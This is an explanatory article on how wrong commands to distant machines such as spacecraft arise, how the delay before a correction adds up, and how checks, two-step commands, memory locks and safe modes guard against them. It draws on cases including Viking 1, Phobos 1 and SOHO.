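# Wrong commands to distant autonomous machines: how operators prevent them, survive them and recover

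## How commands reach a distant machine, and how they go wrong

Operators direct many machines that they cannot see or touch, such as spacecraft, drones, driverless cars, servers in data centres and, in recent years, AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step direction. The operator is the person or team that sends commands to the machine and is responsible for it. The operator decides what the machine should do, turns that into a command the machine accepts, sends it, and learns the result afterwards, sometimes days later.

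A wrong command does not do what the operator intended, and either it has the correct form and the machine accepts it, or the operator should never have sent it. The radio and computer can both work, and the machine can carry out exactly what it received, yet end up facing the wrong way or with its heaters off. Much of the vocabulary for such errors comes from spaceflight, particularly from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the Californian centre that runs many of NASA's planetary missions. JPL counts what it calls command file errors. *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) gives JPL's definition as an error in a file of commands sent to the spacecraft, an error in developing and delivering such a file, or the omission of a file that should have been sent. An error counts even if it did no harm, which is sensible, since the same error in another week might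 have ended the mission.

### From intention to effect

Suppose an operator wants an Earth-observation satellite to send down a stored picture. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) breaks this request into six commands, each with a start time and a duration. The commands depend on one another. For example, the modulator, which puts the picture data onto a radio wave, must not come on until the signal amplifier is on, and it must stay on throughout the transfer. A command sequence is a list like this, often time-tagged, that the machine works through without further contact. An observation satellite's sequence can contain thousands of commands.

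Mission teams start planning long before they write commands. According to *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), a Mars rover team at JPL plans its science campaigns weeks to months ahead, then settles the next one to three Martian days using the newest data. For the Cassini mission to Saturn, the team planned the trajectory ten years before the main mission, drafted the command sequence two years before it, and began the last round of revision about 20 weeks before execution. Planning produces a timeline of activities, which the team turns into commands with the help of sequencing software.

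The file is then checked, and the easiest checks need only its text. *Command Errors*, a technical note on spacecraft ground systems, lists them: whether the command exists, whether it has the right number of arguments, whether those are of the right type and within the permitted range, and whether the mission has approved the command for use. Flight rules are harder to check. Many have the form "do not execute command X in condition Y". Finding X in a file is trivial, but Y may concern the state of the spacecraft at some future moment, which can be difficult or impossible to check. The note therefore recommends a result besides pass and fail for cases where the software found X but could not determine whether Y holds, so that somebody follows it up. The next step is simulation, on models of the spacecraft or on copies of its computers and hardware on the ground.

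Strict checks raise false alarms, and people get used to dismissing them. *Command Errors* describes a case from the Mars Science Laboratory, the mission of the Curiosity rover. Before the mission changed its flight software, warnings that a sequence had been written for the wrong version were false, but the same warnings became true once the new software was in use.

Somebody must also approve the file. The *IBEX Command Approval Checklist* (2020), a form for a NASA satellite that studies the outer boundary of the solar system, names the exact versions of two files, one for the spacecraft and one for its instruments. The version numbers matter because an approval of version 1 does not cover version 2. The form also gives the times of the orbit's events to the second, refers to a report of constraint violations, and has columns for each check, its date and the person who did it.

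The uplink is the signal that carries commands to the machine. NASA's *Chapter 15*, part of an introduction to spaceflight, describes the mission controller at JPL who sends them, called the "Ace". The Ace needs to know where the spacecraft will be when the signal arrives, because by then the spacecraft may have turned its antenna away from Earth or passed behind a planet. At this last step on the ground, a controller can pick the wrong file from a set with similar names, or send a hastily built file containing an error that a longer review would have caught. Some projects let controllers type commands at the keyboard and send them directly, but others forbid this because a single typing error could go undetected.

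The machine either runs a command at once or stores it in memory to run later. In the quiet cruise between planets, one load of commands may last for weeks or months, but at the closest point of a flyby a long and complex load may run out within hours. While a wrong command waits, it produces no symptoms but also does no harm. NASA notes that teams do discover mistakes in sequences already on board and send further commands to deal with them. Readback lets the operator check a command before it runs. The machine returns what it has stored, or what it is about to do, and the operator compares that with what was intended.

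After the machine executes its commands, the operator has only telemetry to go by. This is the data the machine sends back about its own state, largely measurements over time and records of events. JPL's engineers call matching telemetry to commands "closing the U", with commands going up one arm of the letter and evidence coming down the other. This is fairly simple with a fixed sequence, because the team can predict the spacecraft's state and look for a difference. Castano and colleagues expect it to become much harder when a spacecraft receives goals and schedules its own activities. Many courses of action may then be correct, and the on-board planner may work around a weakening part so well that nobody on the ground notices.

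### The delay sum

If a command turns out to be wrong once it has taken effect, the machine goes on acting on it until a correction arrives. That takes:

time uncorrected = signal back + noticing + deciding + signal out

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, has the longest signal delay of any machine. It reached a distance of one light-day on 18 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* (2026), so a radio signal now takes 24 hours each way. The project manager, Suzanne Dodd, told Strickland (2025), in *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026*, that a greeting sent at 8 on Monday morning brings an answer at about 8 on Wednesday. A wrong command sent at the same time would take effect at 8 on Tuesday, and the first telemetry showing the effect would reach Earth at 8 on Wednesday. If operators took four hours to notice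 the problem and another twenty to find the cause and to write and check a correction, the correction would leave at 8 on Thursday and arrive at 8 on Friday. The wrong command would by then have been in effect for 24 + 4 + 20 + 24, or 72 hours.

The four hours and the twenty are assumptions, and probably optimistic ones. On 14 November 2026 the Voyager team found that the carrier signal it was receiving from the spacecraft had no data on it, and NASA said identifying the cause could take weeks or longer. NASA suspects a fault in an on-board computer, not a wrong command, but the case gives an idea of how large the human terms can become.

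Waits between contacts can dominate the delay even near Earth. A signal reaches a satellite in low orbit in a few thousandths of a second, but Mussot and colleagues report that operators can typically upload a sequence only four to eight times a day. If the uploads are evenly spaced, they are three to six hours apart, and a finished correction waits an average of an hour and a half to three hours for the next one. That wait belongs in the sum under "signal out". For a server, the signal terms are close to zero, so nearly all the delay comes from noticing the error and deciding what to do.

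A correction can prevent lasting harm only if the signal's round trip, plus the time the operator takes to notice the error and decide on a response, is shorter than the time the wrong command needs to do that harm. If a spacecraft more than five light-minutes away wrongly fires a thruster for ten minutes, the firing will be over before any correction can arrive, even if the operator notices and decides instantly.

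### Why checksums and encryption do not help

Engineers protect the uplink with checksums, encryption and authentication. A checksum is a short number computed from the contents of a message. The receiver computes it again and rejects the message if the two numbers differ, which catches nearly all accidental corruption. Encryption and authentication use secret keys to keep outsiders from reading commands or forging them.

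A wrong command from the operator passes all of these checks, because it arrives intact from a sender with the right key. The message doesn't contain the operator's intention, so the machine can't compare the two. An on-board computer can reject an angle of 400 degrees as out of range, but it can't reject 12 degrees when the operator meant 21. *Command Errors* makes the same point about checks on the ground, where no fixed set can establish that a file matches what its author meant. The author has to run the file somewhere harmless and look at what happens.

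### What can be wrong with a command

Most wrong commands fit one of six descriptions. The examples below are illustrative, and several are based on constraints and errors from Mussot and colleagues and from *Command Errors*.

| What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | A command gives the wrong direction for Earth, and the antenna turns away. |
| Version | A sequence for the old flight software goes up after an upgrade and leaves a new parameter unset. |
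| Address | A command meant for one satellite in a constellation goes to its neighbour. |
| Order or time | The modulator receives its command to switch on before the amplifier is on. |
| Duplicate | An operator sends "turn by 10 degrees" twice, and the spacecraft turns by 20. |
| Omission | Nobody sends the file that switches on a heater before an eclipse. |

Whether a duplicate command does harm depends on how the command is defined. Repeating "turn by 10 degrees" turns the machine too far, whereas repeating "point at the Sun" leaves it pointing at the Sun. Omissions deserve more suspicion than they tend to get, because an omitted command leaves no file for a reviewer to check. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, holds that omissions are the most frequent type of error because an action can drop out when a person forms the plan, while the person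 holds the intention in memory, during execution, or in the final check that everything is done. Interruptions cause both omissions and duplicates. People who return to a task may skip a step because they think they had got further than they had, or repeat one because they think they had got less far.

The table sorts commands by their defect but doesn't show how the defect arose. In *Understanding adverse events*, Reason (1995) distinguishes slips, in which a person fails to carry out a correct plan, from mistakes, in which the person carries out a wrong one. His medical examples also apply to commands. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. One who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake. Both prescriptions contain a wrong value, and nobody could tell from the value alone which kind of error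 produced it.

Slips and mistakes call for different checks. Readback exposes a slip because the stored value differs from the one the operator meant to send, but it can't expose a mistake, because then the two values match. Catching a mistake takes a simulation, or a colleague who knows something the command's author does not. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason as saying that mistakes are much harder to detect and can pass unnoticed for long periods. At JPL, Meshkat's *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors* models slips and mistakes as separate causes of command error.

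Neither term measures blame or damage. Reason warns against assuming that only a huge blunder could cause a disaster, because the cause is often an ordinary absent-minded slip made where slips are dangerous.

### Commands that are unsafe only in context

Engineers have another way of looking at the matter, which leaves psychology aside. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, draws her basic picture as a loop. A controller, human or automatic, issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it; from the feedback it forms a "process model", its beliefs about the state of the process, and it chooses the next command according to those beliefs. STPA stands for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of going through such loops in search of trouble before it occurs. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*,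 define an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. They name four kinds:

- the controller does not give a command that is needed;
- the controller gives a command that leads to a hazard;
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long, which applies only to commands with a duration.

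The *STPA Handbook* calls this list "provably complete". That is plausible for the form of a command, but the analyst still has to think up the contexts, which is the difficult part. An aircraft needs to brake after landing, but braking during take-off is dangerous. Leveson and Thomas remark that engineers would not have built in a command that was unsafe in every context.

Most of the six defects in the table fit easily into this list. Wrong values belong to the second kind, which the *STPA Handbook* divides further into commands that are too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. A wrong address is harder to place because a single error produces two unsafe control actions. One machine receives a command it should not have, and another does not receive a command it needed.

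Distance weakens the loop in two places, the process model and the timing. Leveson and Thomas describe a common flaw in which a controller assumes that its earlier commands worked, especially where no feedback shows whether they did. After every command, a distant operator has no such feedback until telemetry arrives. Timing matters because the method turns each unsafe control action into a requirement, and for human operators Thomas gives the pattern "provide command X within Y seconds of F". If Y is shorter than the total delay, no distant operator can meet the requirement, however well trained, so only the machine itself can do the job.

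### Prevention, survival and recovery

In Reason's view, people cannot eradicate errors, but they can arrange working conditions so that errors are less likely and easier to recover from. The Aerospace Corporation (2013) similarly divides its advice to satellite operators into preventive measures and recovery measures. A distant machine also needs a defence between prevention and recovery, because it has to survive until help arrives.

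Prevention covers all the checks, simulations, second readers and signatures that come before the uplink. It is the only defence that works before an error can do harm. Because prevention takes time, NASA considers prepared sequences less risky than commands sent in real time, and an operator hurrying to repair one error can easily make another.

Survival depends on fault protection, the on-board hardware and software that detects trouble and responds without the operator. Its usual last resort is safe mode, a simple, stable state that the machine enters on its own while it waits for help. The observation satellites described by Mussot and colleagues enter safe mode by stopping the mission plan, shutting down everything inessential and turning their solar panels to the Sun. Recovery takes hours to days, and the satellite takes no pictures during that time, so operators test their command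 sequences thoroughly to avoid triggering safe mode.

Fault protection responds to symptoms, but a wrong command may cause none that the machine can detect. *Command Errors* lists cases that fault protection cannot guard against, including wrong inputs to a manoeuvre, wrong observation times, wrong values for the direction of Earth, and the unintended deletion of a sequence. In each case, all the spacecraft's measurements of its own health may be normal.

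In recovery, operators find out what happened and send commands that return the machine to a good state. They need telemetry from the machine, and it must still be able to receive commands. A wrong command can cut off both, as happened in 2023 when one turned Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth.

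## 1977 to 1988: on-board protection and the first losses to a wrong command

In 1978 NASA nearly lost the ability to command Voyager 2, apparently because nobody had sent it a command for a week. NASA lost the Viking 1 lander on Mars in 1982, and the Soviet Union lost Phobos 1 on the way there in 1988, each after the spacecraft accepted a wrong command. The outcomes differed partly because of what each machine could still do by itself once contact failed.

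### From a bad reading to safe mode

Fault protection consists of many small routines, each checking for one kind of trouble. A routine begins with a monitor, usually software, that compares a measurement with a limit at regular intervals. The measurement might be the battery's voltage or the angle between the solar panels and the Sun.

A single bad reading may be false, since sensors glitch and radiation can corrupt a value, so the monitor counts how many bad readings occur in a row. A good reading resets this persistence count to zero. If a monitor read a sensor once a second and one reading in a thousand were false, acting on every bad reading would cause about 86 false alarms a day. Waiting for three in a row would reduce that to about one in thirty years if the false readings were independent, but would add a two-second delay. In practice, false readings are often not independent. A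 broken sensor may give only false readings, and no count protects against that, so engineers often compare several sensors. They also have to keep the required count low enough for the machine to respond before the harm becomes permanent.

When the count reaches its limit, the computer runs a response, a short command sequence that engineers stored in advance. The response may start with a mild step, such as switching to a backup unit, and move to harsher ones if the trouble continues. In January 2020 Voyager 2 failed to complete a routine rotation to calibrate its magnetic-field instrument and went into a low-power mode, according to Discover Magazine's *NASA Recovers Function on Voyager 2 Spacecraft After Minor Glitch*. In October 2024 Voyager 1 turned off its main transmitter and switched to a much fainter one that it had last used to reach Earth in 1981. Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses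 contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter* reported that engineers suspected fault protection had triggered repeatedly. They regained contact within days.

If the milder responses fail, the machine enters safe mode and normally abandons the command sequence it was running, so any wrong commands left in that sequence never run. But safe mode depends on some working hardware and correct settings, and operators can stop it from working properly, as they did in 1998 with the solar observatory SOHO.

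### The command-loss timer and Voyager 2

A dead receiver is hard to detect on board, because a working receiver also picks up nothing when nobody is sending. Engineers therefore use a command-loss timer, an on-board clock that every valid command resets. If the clock runs out, the computer responds as if the fault were on board and switches to another receiver or antenna. If no command arrives, it tries the next combination. With a seven-day timer and three alternatives tried for one day each, a machine on which only the third works can receive commands again nine days after the last one it received. A shorter timer would reduce that wait, but it would also run out whenever the operators were too busy to send a command for a few days.

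By the usual account, Voyager 2's operators sent no command for a week in April 1978, so the on-board timer ran out and the spacecraft switched from its working main receiver to its faulty backup. Some hours later the on-board routine switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. The team then had to wait for the timer to run out again and select the backup, and find a way to get a command through it.

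A capacitor had shorted in the circuit that lets the backup receiver follow the frequency of an incoming signal, and the damage was permanent. According to *Voyager mission telecommunication firsts*, the receiver could then lock on only within a frequency range much smaller than the drift of its own oscillator, which shifts as the spacecraft warms and cools. Operators kept full command of the spacecraft, but they have to predict which frequency the receiver can detect, allow for the motion of the Earth and the spacecraft, and tune the ground transmitter to match.

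NASA's *Receiver 1 Power Converter Failure on Voyager 2 (1978)* (1996) attributes the main receiver's failure to over-length screws, which brought conductive parts into contact with poorly insulated areas. The timer didn't break either receiver. Switching the main one off and on may have hastened its failure, but that is a guess. The timer's weakness was that it could not distinguish an omission on the ground from a fault in the radio. But it also restored the command link, since no command could get through until it had selected the backup receiver a second time.

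With only one damaged receiver left, the team prepared for its failure too. They stored a backup mission on board that would make a minimum set of observations and send them to Earth without further commands. theLogBook.com's *backup mission load* reports that the first version covered Jupiter and Saturn, and that after the Jupiter encounter NASA replaced it with one for Saturn and Uranus, which the spacecraft would not reach until 1986. The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* still includes a backup load of this kind as one of the four elements of its sequencing strategy.

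### Viking 1: a battery update in the wrong place

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. By 1982 it ran largely by itself, storing pictures and weather readings and transmitting them in weekly contacts. A program in its memory kept its dish antenna pointed at Earth and would not need renewal until 1994. The lander could transmit only through this dish. One of its two receivers had failed, and engineers had permanently wired the other to the same dish. Communication in both directions therefore depended on the pointing program (Mudgway, 1983, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*).

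In January 1982 three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity. In August a group of experts recommended a new way of charging them, which included discharging them to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. A station in Australia sent the commands for this change on 19 November. The lander's expected transmission did not arrive, and the project declared an emergency the next day.

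At first the team suspected that low voltage had tripped a protective switch, and on 23 November it sent commands to close the switch and charge the batteries more often. By 26 November it had traced the fault to the new battery values, which had overwritten the antenna's pointing data in memory. The antenna was still moving on schedule, but with battery settings as its directions it would face Earth only by chance.

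The command had passed a check. After the main mission, NASA had retired the three computers that handled Viking's commands automatically, so project staff sent each command sequence to the station by teletype and station staff typed it in. One pass in September 1982 involved twelve commands, written as rows of hexadecimal digits. Analysts then recalled the stored digits and validated the bit pattern. This check could confirm that the station held the pattern the project had designed, but not what the pattern would overwrite on Mars. Mudgway calls the manual procedure cumbersome and very susceptible to human error, and praises the staff for how seldom they made mistakes. In this case the fault seems to have been in the design of the sequence, not in the typing.

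Viking 1 had a kind of command-loss timer. In January 1982 engineers had sent up a program that would start transmissions automatically after eight contacts in a row without a command, a wait of 56 to 64 days. They needed a waiver because NASA required operators to be able to turn a spacecraft's transmitter on and off by command. The program was designed for the loss of the last receiver and would have handled that well, but it transmitted through the dish, whose pointing data the battery update had just destroyed.

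The rescue attempt produced further errors. On 9 December the team discovered that three earlier transmissions were invalid because somebody had left out a required sequence of 256 idle bits. Two days later the ground transmitter failed several times, and only 36 of 60 planned commands went out. The new recovery plan needed at least 30 commands every twenty minutes, but manual commanding allowed at most 24 at a time, and each took two minutes to load and verify. Engineers wrote software to send commands at the faster rate and first used it on 1 February 1983. None of these efforts brought a signal from the lander. In April JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) reported that engineers had given up, except that they would listen for an automatic transmission on 5 May and then try one more set of commands.

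The overwritten data explain the loss of contact, but they may not explain why four months of commands to the lander failed to restore it. The team calculated that a command from the powerful ground transmitter should have been strong enough even if it reached the dish from the side. The engineers considered whether the lander's computer had lost power or the antenna had stuck.

### Phobos 1: a missing character

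The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 on 7 July 1988 to study Mars and its moon Phobos. On 2 September the spacecraft missed a scheduled communication session. RussianSpaceWeb's *The Fobos mission* reports that engineers were moving flight control from Yevpatoria in Crimea to the main centre near Moscow at the time, and had sent a large set of commands to cover the break in communications. A missing digit turned part of this set into a command to deactivate attitude control, which keeps the spacecraft facing the right way. The spacecraft's solar panels slowly turned away from the Sun, and it lost power.

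Accounts differ on the error and the dates. Roald Sagdeev, who headed the Space Research Institute in Moscow, spoke of a single omitted character, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). In other accounts it is a letter or a hyphen. The Space Review dates the upload to 29 August, and other sources give dates from 28 to 31 August. *Brief history of the Phobos mission* (Sagdeev and Zakharov, 1989) puts the loss of contact on 1 September, a day before the missed session.

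The skipped check matters more than which character was missing. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the rules required a test on the ground, but nobody ran it because the prototype system was not in operation. In another common version, a computer was supposed to proofread all commands, but it was out of order, and a technician sent the file without waiting for a repair. The two versions may describe the same event. In both, the equipment for a required check was unavailable, and nothing in the system prevented the team from sending the file unchecked.

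In one version that RussianSpaceWeb gives, the faulty command should have switched on a gamma-ray spectrometer but instead started a program that engineers had used to test attitude control before launch and had not had time to erase. The program ended by switching attitude control off, which is harmless on a test stand. *Science* reported much the same in 1989, and the combination of a missing character and a leftover test program is probably the best-supported account.

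*Science* attributed the outcome to "malignant bad luck", but the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that the cause was bad design. If radio noise had corrupted the command, he said, people would have blamed the designers for failing to protect against a known hazard, and human error is at least as predictable as noise. The controller who left out the character also tracked down the error, and was barred from later work on the mission. Norman complained that blaming him left the command language as dangerous as before. He also warned that press reports of such failures are often incomplete and written too early, and he counted the *Science* report among them.

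Signals needed only minutes to reach Phobos 1, but several days passed between the upload and the missed session. The Los Angeles Times' *Solar Study Plan Hindered as Soviet Spacecraft Phobos 1 Loses Contact* reported that some American experts still hoped the on-board computers would correct the problem if the wobbling spacecraft happened to turn its solar sensors towards the Sun. But the spacecraft was most likely to settle in an attitude that probably kept the backs of its panels to the Sun. The Soviet team declared the mission over on 3 November.

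### Two-step commands

One way to guard against an error like this is to require two commands for a dangerous action. NASA's *Commanding 1102* (1988), a workbook for training flight controllers, describes the scheme used on the Space Shuttle. Each command word had 48 bits. The first 16 identified the orbiter, the on-board computer or function, the type of command and the word's place in a series, and the other 32 carried the content. One bit of the type code marked a command as single-stage or two-stage. The orbiter carried out a single-stage command as soon as its computer had validated it, and controllers on the ground learned from telemetry whether it had worked.

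The orbiter's computer stored a two-stage command in a buffer and sent a copy back to the ground, where it was compared with the original by program or by eye. If the two matched, controllers sent a separate command to execute the buffer. Another command cleared it. Many two-stage commands loaded data, such as the orbiter's position and velocity or guidance targets. Viking's battery update was also a data load, and a wrong data load can do harm long after it arrives.

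A two-step command also needs a time-out. Without one, an operator who arms an action and then forgets about it leaves the machine a single command away from the hazard, perhaps for months. The following example uses made-up times for a valve on a spacecraft 20 light-minutes away, with a time-out of 60 minutes:

1. At 12:00 the command "arm valve 3" reaches the spacecraft. The computer stores it, starts the timer and sends back a copy, but the valve stays shut.
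2. At 12:20 the copy reaches Earth. The operator compares it with the plan, finds that it is right, and at 12:30 sends "open valve 3".
3. At 12:50 this second command arrives. The computer checks that a valve is armed, that it is the same valve, and that the timer is still running. It opens the valve and cancels the arming.

If the operator had taken 25 minutes over the comparison, the second command would have arrived at 13:05. By then the computer would have cancelled the arming, and it would have rejected the command. The time-out must therefore be longer than the round trip plus the time for checking:

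time-out > signal back + checking + signal out

This makes the method awkward at great distances, because the farther away the machine is, the longer it has to stay armed. An operator can avoid the wait by putting both commands in one file. The pair still protects against a stray or garbled command, but nobody checks the readback between the two steps.

Industrial control uses the same method, called "select before operate". A controller who wants to open a circuit breaker in a distant substation first selects it. The equipment there confirms that the breaker exists and is available for control, and reserves it for a short time. It then accepts an "operate" message only if the message matches the selection and arrives before the reservation expires. DNP3 and IEC 61850, two standards for communication with such equipment, both support this method. They also allow direct operation in one step,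 which engineers can use where a wrong action would do little harm.

How much protection this gives depends on whether a person or a program makes the comparison. Some control software sends the "select" and the "operate" after a single click, and the Shuttle's ground computer could compare and execute automatically. Such programs compare the machine's copy with the command that was sent, so the two match even if the operator picked the wrong breaker or left out a digit. Somebody has to compare the copy with the plan to catch these mistakes.

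### No single action may start a hazard

NPR 7150.2, NASA's requirements for software engineering, prohibits any single event or action from starting an identified hazard in safety-critical software. It also requires an operator to take at least two independent actions to override a software function. The European standard for spacecraft operability, ECSS-E-ST-70-11, similarly separates arming a hazardous function from executing it. If the account of the leftover test is right, Phobos 1 would not have met such a rule, because one faulty command was enough to switch off its attitude control.

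The rule applies only to "identified" hazards, the ones on the engineers' list, which normally include explosive bolts and engine firings. Viking's list probably would not have included a change to battery charging as a threat to the antenna.

Memory protection works without anyone foreseeing that particular connection, because the computer blocks all writing to certain parts of memory until a separate command unlocks them. If Viking's pointing data had been in a locked area, the computer would have rejected the battery update. In 2006 NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor after a similar error, in which operators wrote data to the wrong addresses. NPR 7150.2 has a related requirement that software detect inadvertent changes to memory and recover to a known safe state. Operators must unlock a protected area for every legitimate change, and if they leave it open to save time, the protection is gone.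 Locking also preserves whatever is already there. The Phobos 1 test program was in read-only memory, where no ordinary command from the ground could have removed it.

Under the NASA requirements, software must also reject commands that arrive out of order if running them in that order could cause a hazard, and must check preconditions before running a safety-critical command. To do this, the computer tracks the machine's state and accepts each command only in certain states. For example, "open valve 3" is valid only while valve 3 is armed, and a test that ends by switching off attitude control should be valid only on a test stand. The Shuttle's command words carried marks for the first and last word in a series, so the computer could detect an incomplete series.

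The design of the codes can help too. If every command has a fixed length, one with a missing character is too short and the computer can reject it. If any two valid commands also differ in at least three characters, one or two mistyped characters can't turn a harmless command into a dangerous one.

### When the operator is wrong twice

Two steps are much safer than one only if the errors in them are independent. Suppose operators choose the wrong command once in a hundred times, and miss one wrong command in a hundred on a second look. If these errors are independent, operators execute a wrong command once in ten thousand times. Now suppose half of the wrong choices are slips and half come from a false belief, such as the belief that valve 3 feeds the engine when valve 4 does. On the second look, operators catch nearly all the slips but none of the errors that come from the belief, because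 they expect to see "valve 3" and do see it. They then execute a wrong command about once in two hundred times, roughly fifty times as often as if the errors were independent.

These figures are invented, but Viking's last command illustrates the problem. The team evidently thought the memory locations were safe to use, so they would very likely have confirmed the command if the lander had sent it back before acting on it. A second person working from the same information would probably have agreed. They needed a safeguard that did not depend on what they believed, such as a lock on the memory or a test on a copy of the lander's software. The team had an old simulation program for the lander, and used it after the loss to work out where the antenna was pointing.

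## 1998: how SOHO was lost through ground errors and recovered

Operators lost the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) on 25 June 1998 in a little over five hours, even though it had working fault protection and commands took only about five seconds to reach it. SOHO had observed the Sun since 1996 from a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. The European Space Agency (ESA) owned the spacecraft, Matra Marconi Space had built it, and a contractor's team ran it from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

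The joint NASA/ESA Investigation Board (1998) found that nothing on board had failed and that the ground team had made three errors. Two were in command sequences prepared beforehand. The third came during the emergency, when operators decided to switch off a healthy instrument.

### Gyros A, B and C

SOHO keeps one side facing the Sun. Sun sensors show whether it is tipping away, but they can't show whether it is rolling about the line to the Sun. For that it had three gyroscopes, or gyros, which measure rotation. It could do without them on most days, but it needed them whenever it fired its thrusters. It did this about every two months to reset its reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that normally hold it steady. Each gyro had its own job:

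- Gyro A measured roll during safe mode, which on SOHO was a fixed electronic circuit that worked without the attitude computer.
- Gyro B fed a detector that triggered safe mode if the spacecraft rolled too fast.
- Gyro C measured roll for the attitude computer while it was using the thrusters.

Safe mode depended on gyro A, and the attitude computer also used that gyro for the first step of the recovery from safe mode.

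A routine correction for gyro drift later set SOHO spinning. A gyro shows a small rotation even when the spacecraft is not turning, so engineers measure this drift from time to time and send the value to the onboard computer, which subtracts it from the gyro's readings.

### A missing command and a wrong gain

In late 1996 the team noticed that SOHO's gyros had been running longer than planned, and another European satellite had already had trouble with its own. To reduce wear, the team decided to stop SOHO's gyros between uses. Stopping gyro A was safe only if the on-board software was set to restart it whenever safe mode began. The existing procedure for resting the gyros, IRU-REST, enabled this restart function before ending. The resident engineer from Matra Marconi also reminded the team by e-mail to enable the function every time they stopped gyro A.

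In February 1997 the flight operations team gave another procedure, A_CONFIG_N, an option to stop gyros. Until then it had only configured them after a calibration. The new option stopped gyro A but did not enable the restart. The board attributed this to the author's lack of knowledge of the spacecraft. It also found no reason for the option, since the user's manual called for IRU-REST.

The omission did no harm for sixteen months because nobody used the option. In 1997 the team calibrated the gyros twice, each time the day before a manoeuvre, and used IRU-REST afterwards. In June 1998 a scheduling problem with the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, forced the calibration and the wheel manoeuvre into one day. The gap between them was so short that no gyro needed to be stopped, but the new script had the operators stop gyro A anyway, using the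 option in A_CONFIG_N.

Gyro B's error came from a different sequence. The team set the gyro to high gain for the wheel manoeuvre, but the sequence failed to return it to low gain afterwards, so the detector received a roll rate 20 times the true one. Vandenbussche writes in *SOHO's Recovery* that the team had changed that procedure only in May.

### From the first alarm to silence

The board's timeline, in Universal Time, shows how the errors combined.

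| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June, 23:08 | Operators enable the roll detector with gyro B still at high gain. |
| 23:16 | The detector triggers safe mode, for the fifth time since launch. |
| 25 June, 01:25 | Operators begin the recovery. |
| 01:52 | They set gyro B to low gain. |
| 02:16 | They command the first step out of safe mode, using gyro A for roll. |
| 02:35 | Gyro B picks up a real roll, and SOHO enters safe mode again. |
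| 03:21 | Operators begin a second recovery. |
| 03:53 | They switch gyro B off and leave the roll detector disabled. |
| 04:11 | They repeat the step out of safe mode. |
| 04:38 | SOHO has tipped more than five degrees from the Sun and enters safe mode a third time. |
| 04:43:56 | Telemetry stops. |

After the alarm at 23:16, the operators found and corrected the wrong gain but did not notice that gyro A was not spinning. When the attitude computer took over, it subtracted the drift value from gyro A's reading of zero, which produced a tiny rotation that existed only in the calculation. At under three millionths of a radian per second, this false rotation added up to about a seventh of a degree over some fourteen minutes. The computer fired the thrusters to correct it. Gyro A still showed zero, so the calculated error never shrank, and the thrusters kept firing until SOHO really was rolling.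 Gyro B, now at the right gain, triggered safe mode 44 seconds after the firing began.

Gyro A now showed no roll because it had stopped, while gyro B, which was working, showed a varying roll. A working gyro would also show zero on a steady spacecraft, and Vandenbussche notes that operators expected to see zero in safe mode, so gyro B seemed to be the broken one. It had already caused a false alarm that evening, which may have made it easier to distrust, though that is a guess. The Matra Marconi engineer and the flight operations manager quickly concluded that gyro B was at fault. Standard procedure required a formal review before anyone declared a key component failed, but nobody convened one or noticed that the thruster firings and the Sun-sensor readings did not fit a roll of zero.

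Switching off gyro B removed the only instrument measuring the roll correctly. When the operators repeated the recovery step, the thrusters spun SOHO up as before, but this time they fired for nearly four minutes, until the spacecraft's tilt away from the Sun stopped them. Vandenbussche puts the spin by then at about seven degrees per second, far beyond what safe mode could control. The solar panels swung away from the Sun, and SOHO lost power.

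In James Reason's terms this was a mistake, not a slip, and a readback would only have confirmed that gyro B was off.

### Why the checks missed it

The team modified the procedure A_CONFIG_N without renaming it. The day's script listed only procedure names, so a reviewer could not tell from it that A_CONFIG_N now stopped a gyro. The team recorded the change on an internal form that it did not normally send to ESA, NASA or Matra Marconi, and nobody outside the team knew of the change. No independent engineer checked the commands line by line. The two European specialists who knew the spacecraft best could not easily have done so, because neither knew the language the team used to write its procedures.

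The team tested its changes on a NASA simulator, but the NASA Safety Center's *The Million-Mile Rescue* reports that it tested them one at a time. Such tests could miss two changes that disabled the spacecraft's last defence only in combination. They could show that A_CONFIG_N stopped gyro A on command, but exposing the danger required stopping gyro A and then triggering safe mode. In flight, an unrelated error in gyro B's gain triggered safe mode.

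There had also been warnings. Problems in ground software had caused two earlier safe-mode entries, and someone had recommended a full review of the software and procedures. The team put it off for more urgent work. In June, NASA's simulator showed problems in the week's plan, and its results differed from those of ESA's simulator. Staff were still working out why when the operators began to carry out the plan. NASA's simulator also lacked some of the software changes already running on SOHO, so its results would have been doubtful anyway.

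The team had previously done each block of work in a separate twelve-hour day shift. For 24 to 29 June, it had scheduled a continuous run with the usual core staff and no spare time to catch up. The run included the gyro calibration, two rounds of wheel management, a 24-hour roll and an orbit correction. The team was also trying out a new control centre, where a software change had sent one reaction wheel to the wrong speed shortly before the first alarm. Nobody had time to analyse the gyro calibration results, which the NASA/ESA Investigation Board thought would have been valuable in the recovery.

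### The 48 hours nobody used

SOHO's designers built its safe mode to last at least 48 hours so that engineers could diagnose a fault before sending further commands. The operators started their first recovery after two hours and nine minutes, much of which they spent regaining telemetry and collecting data. They started their second recovery after 46 minutes.

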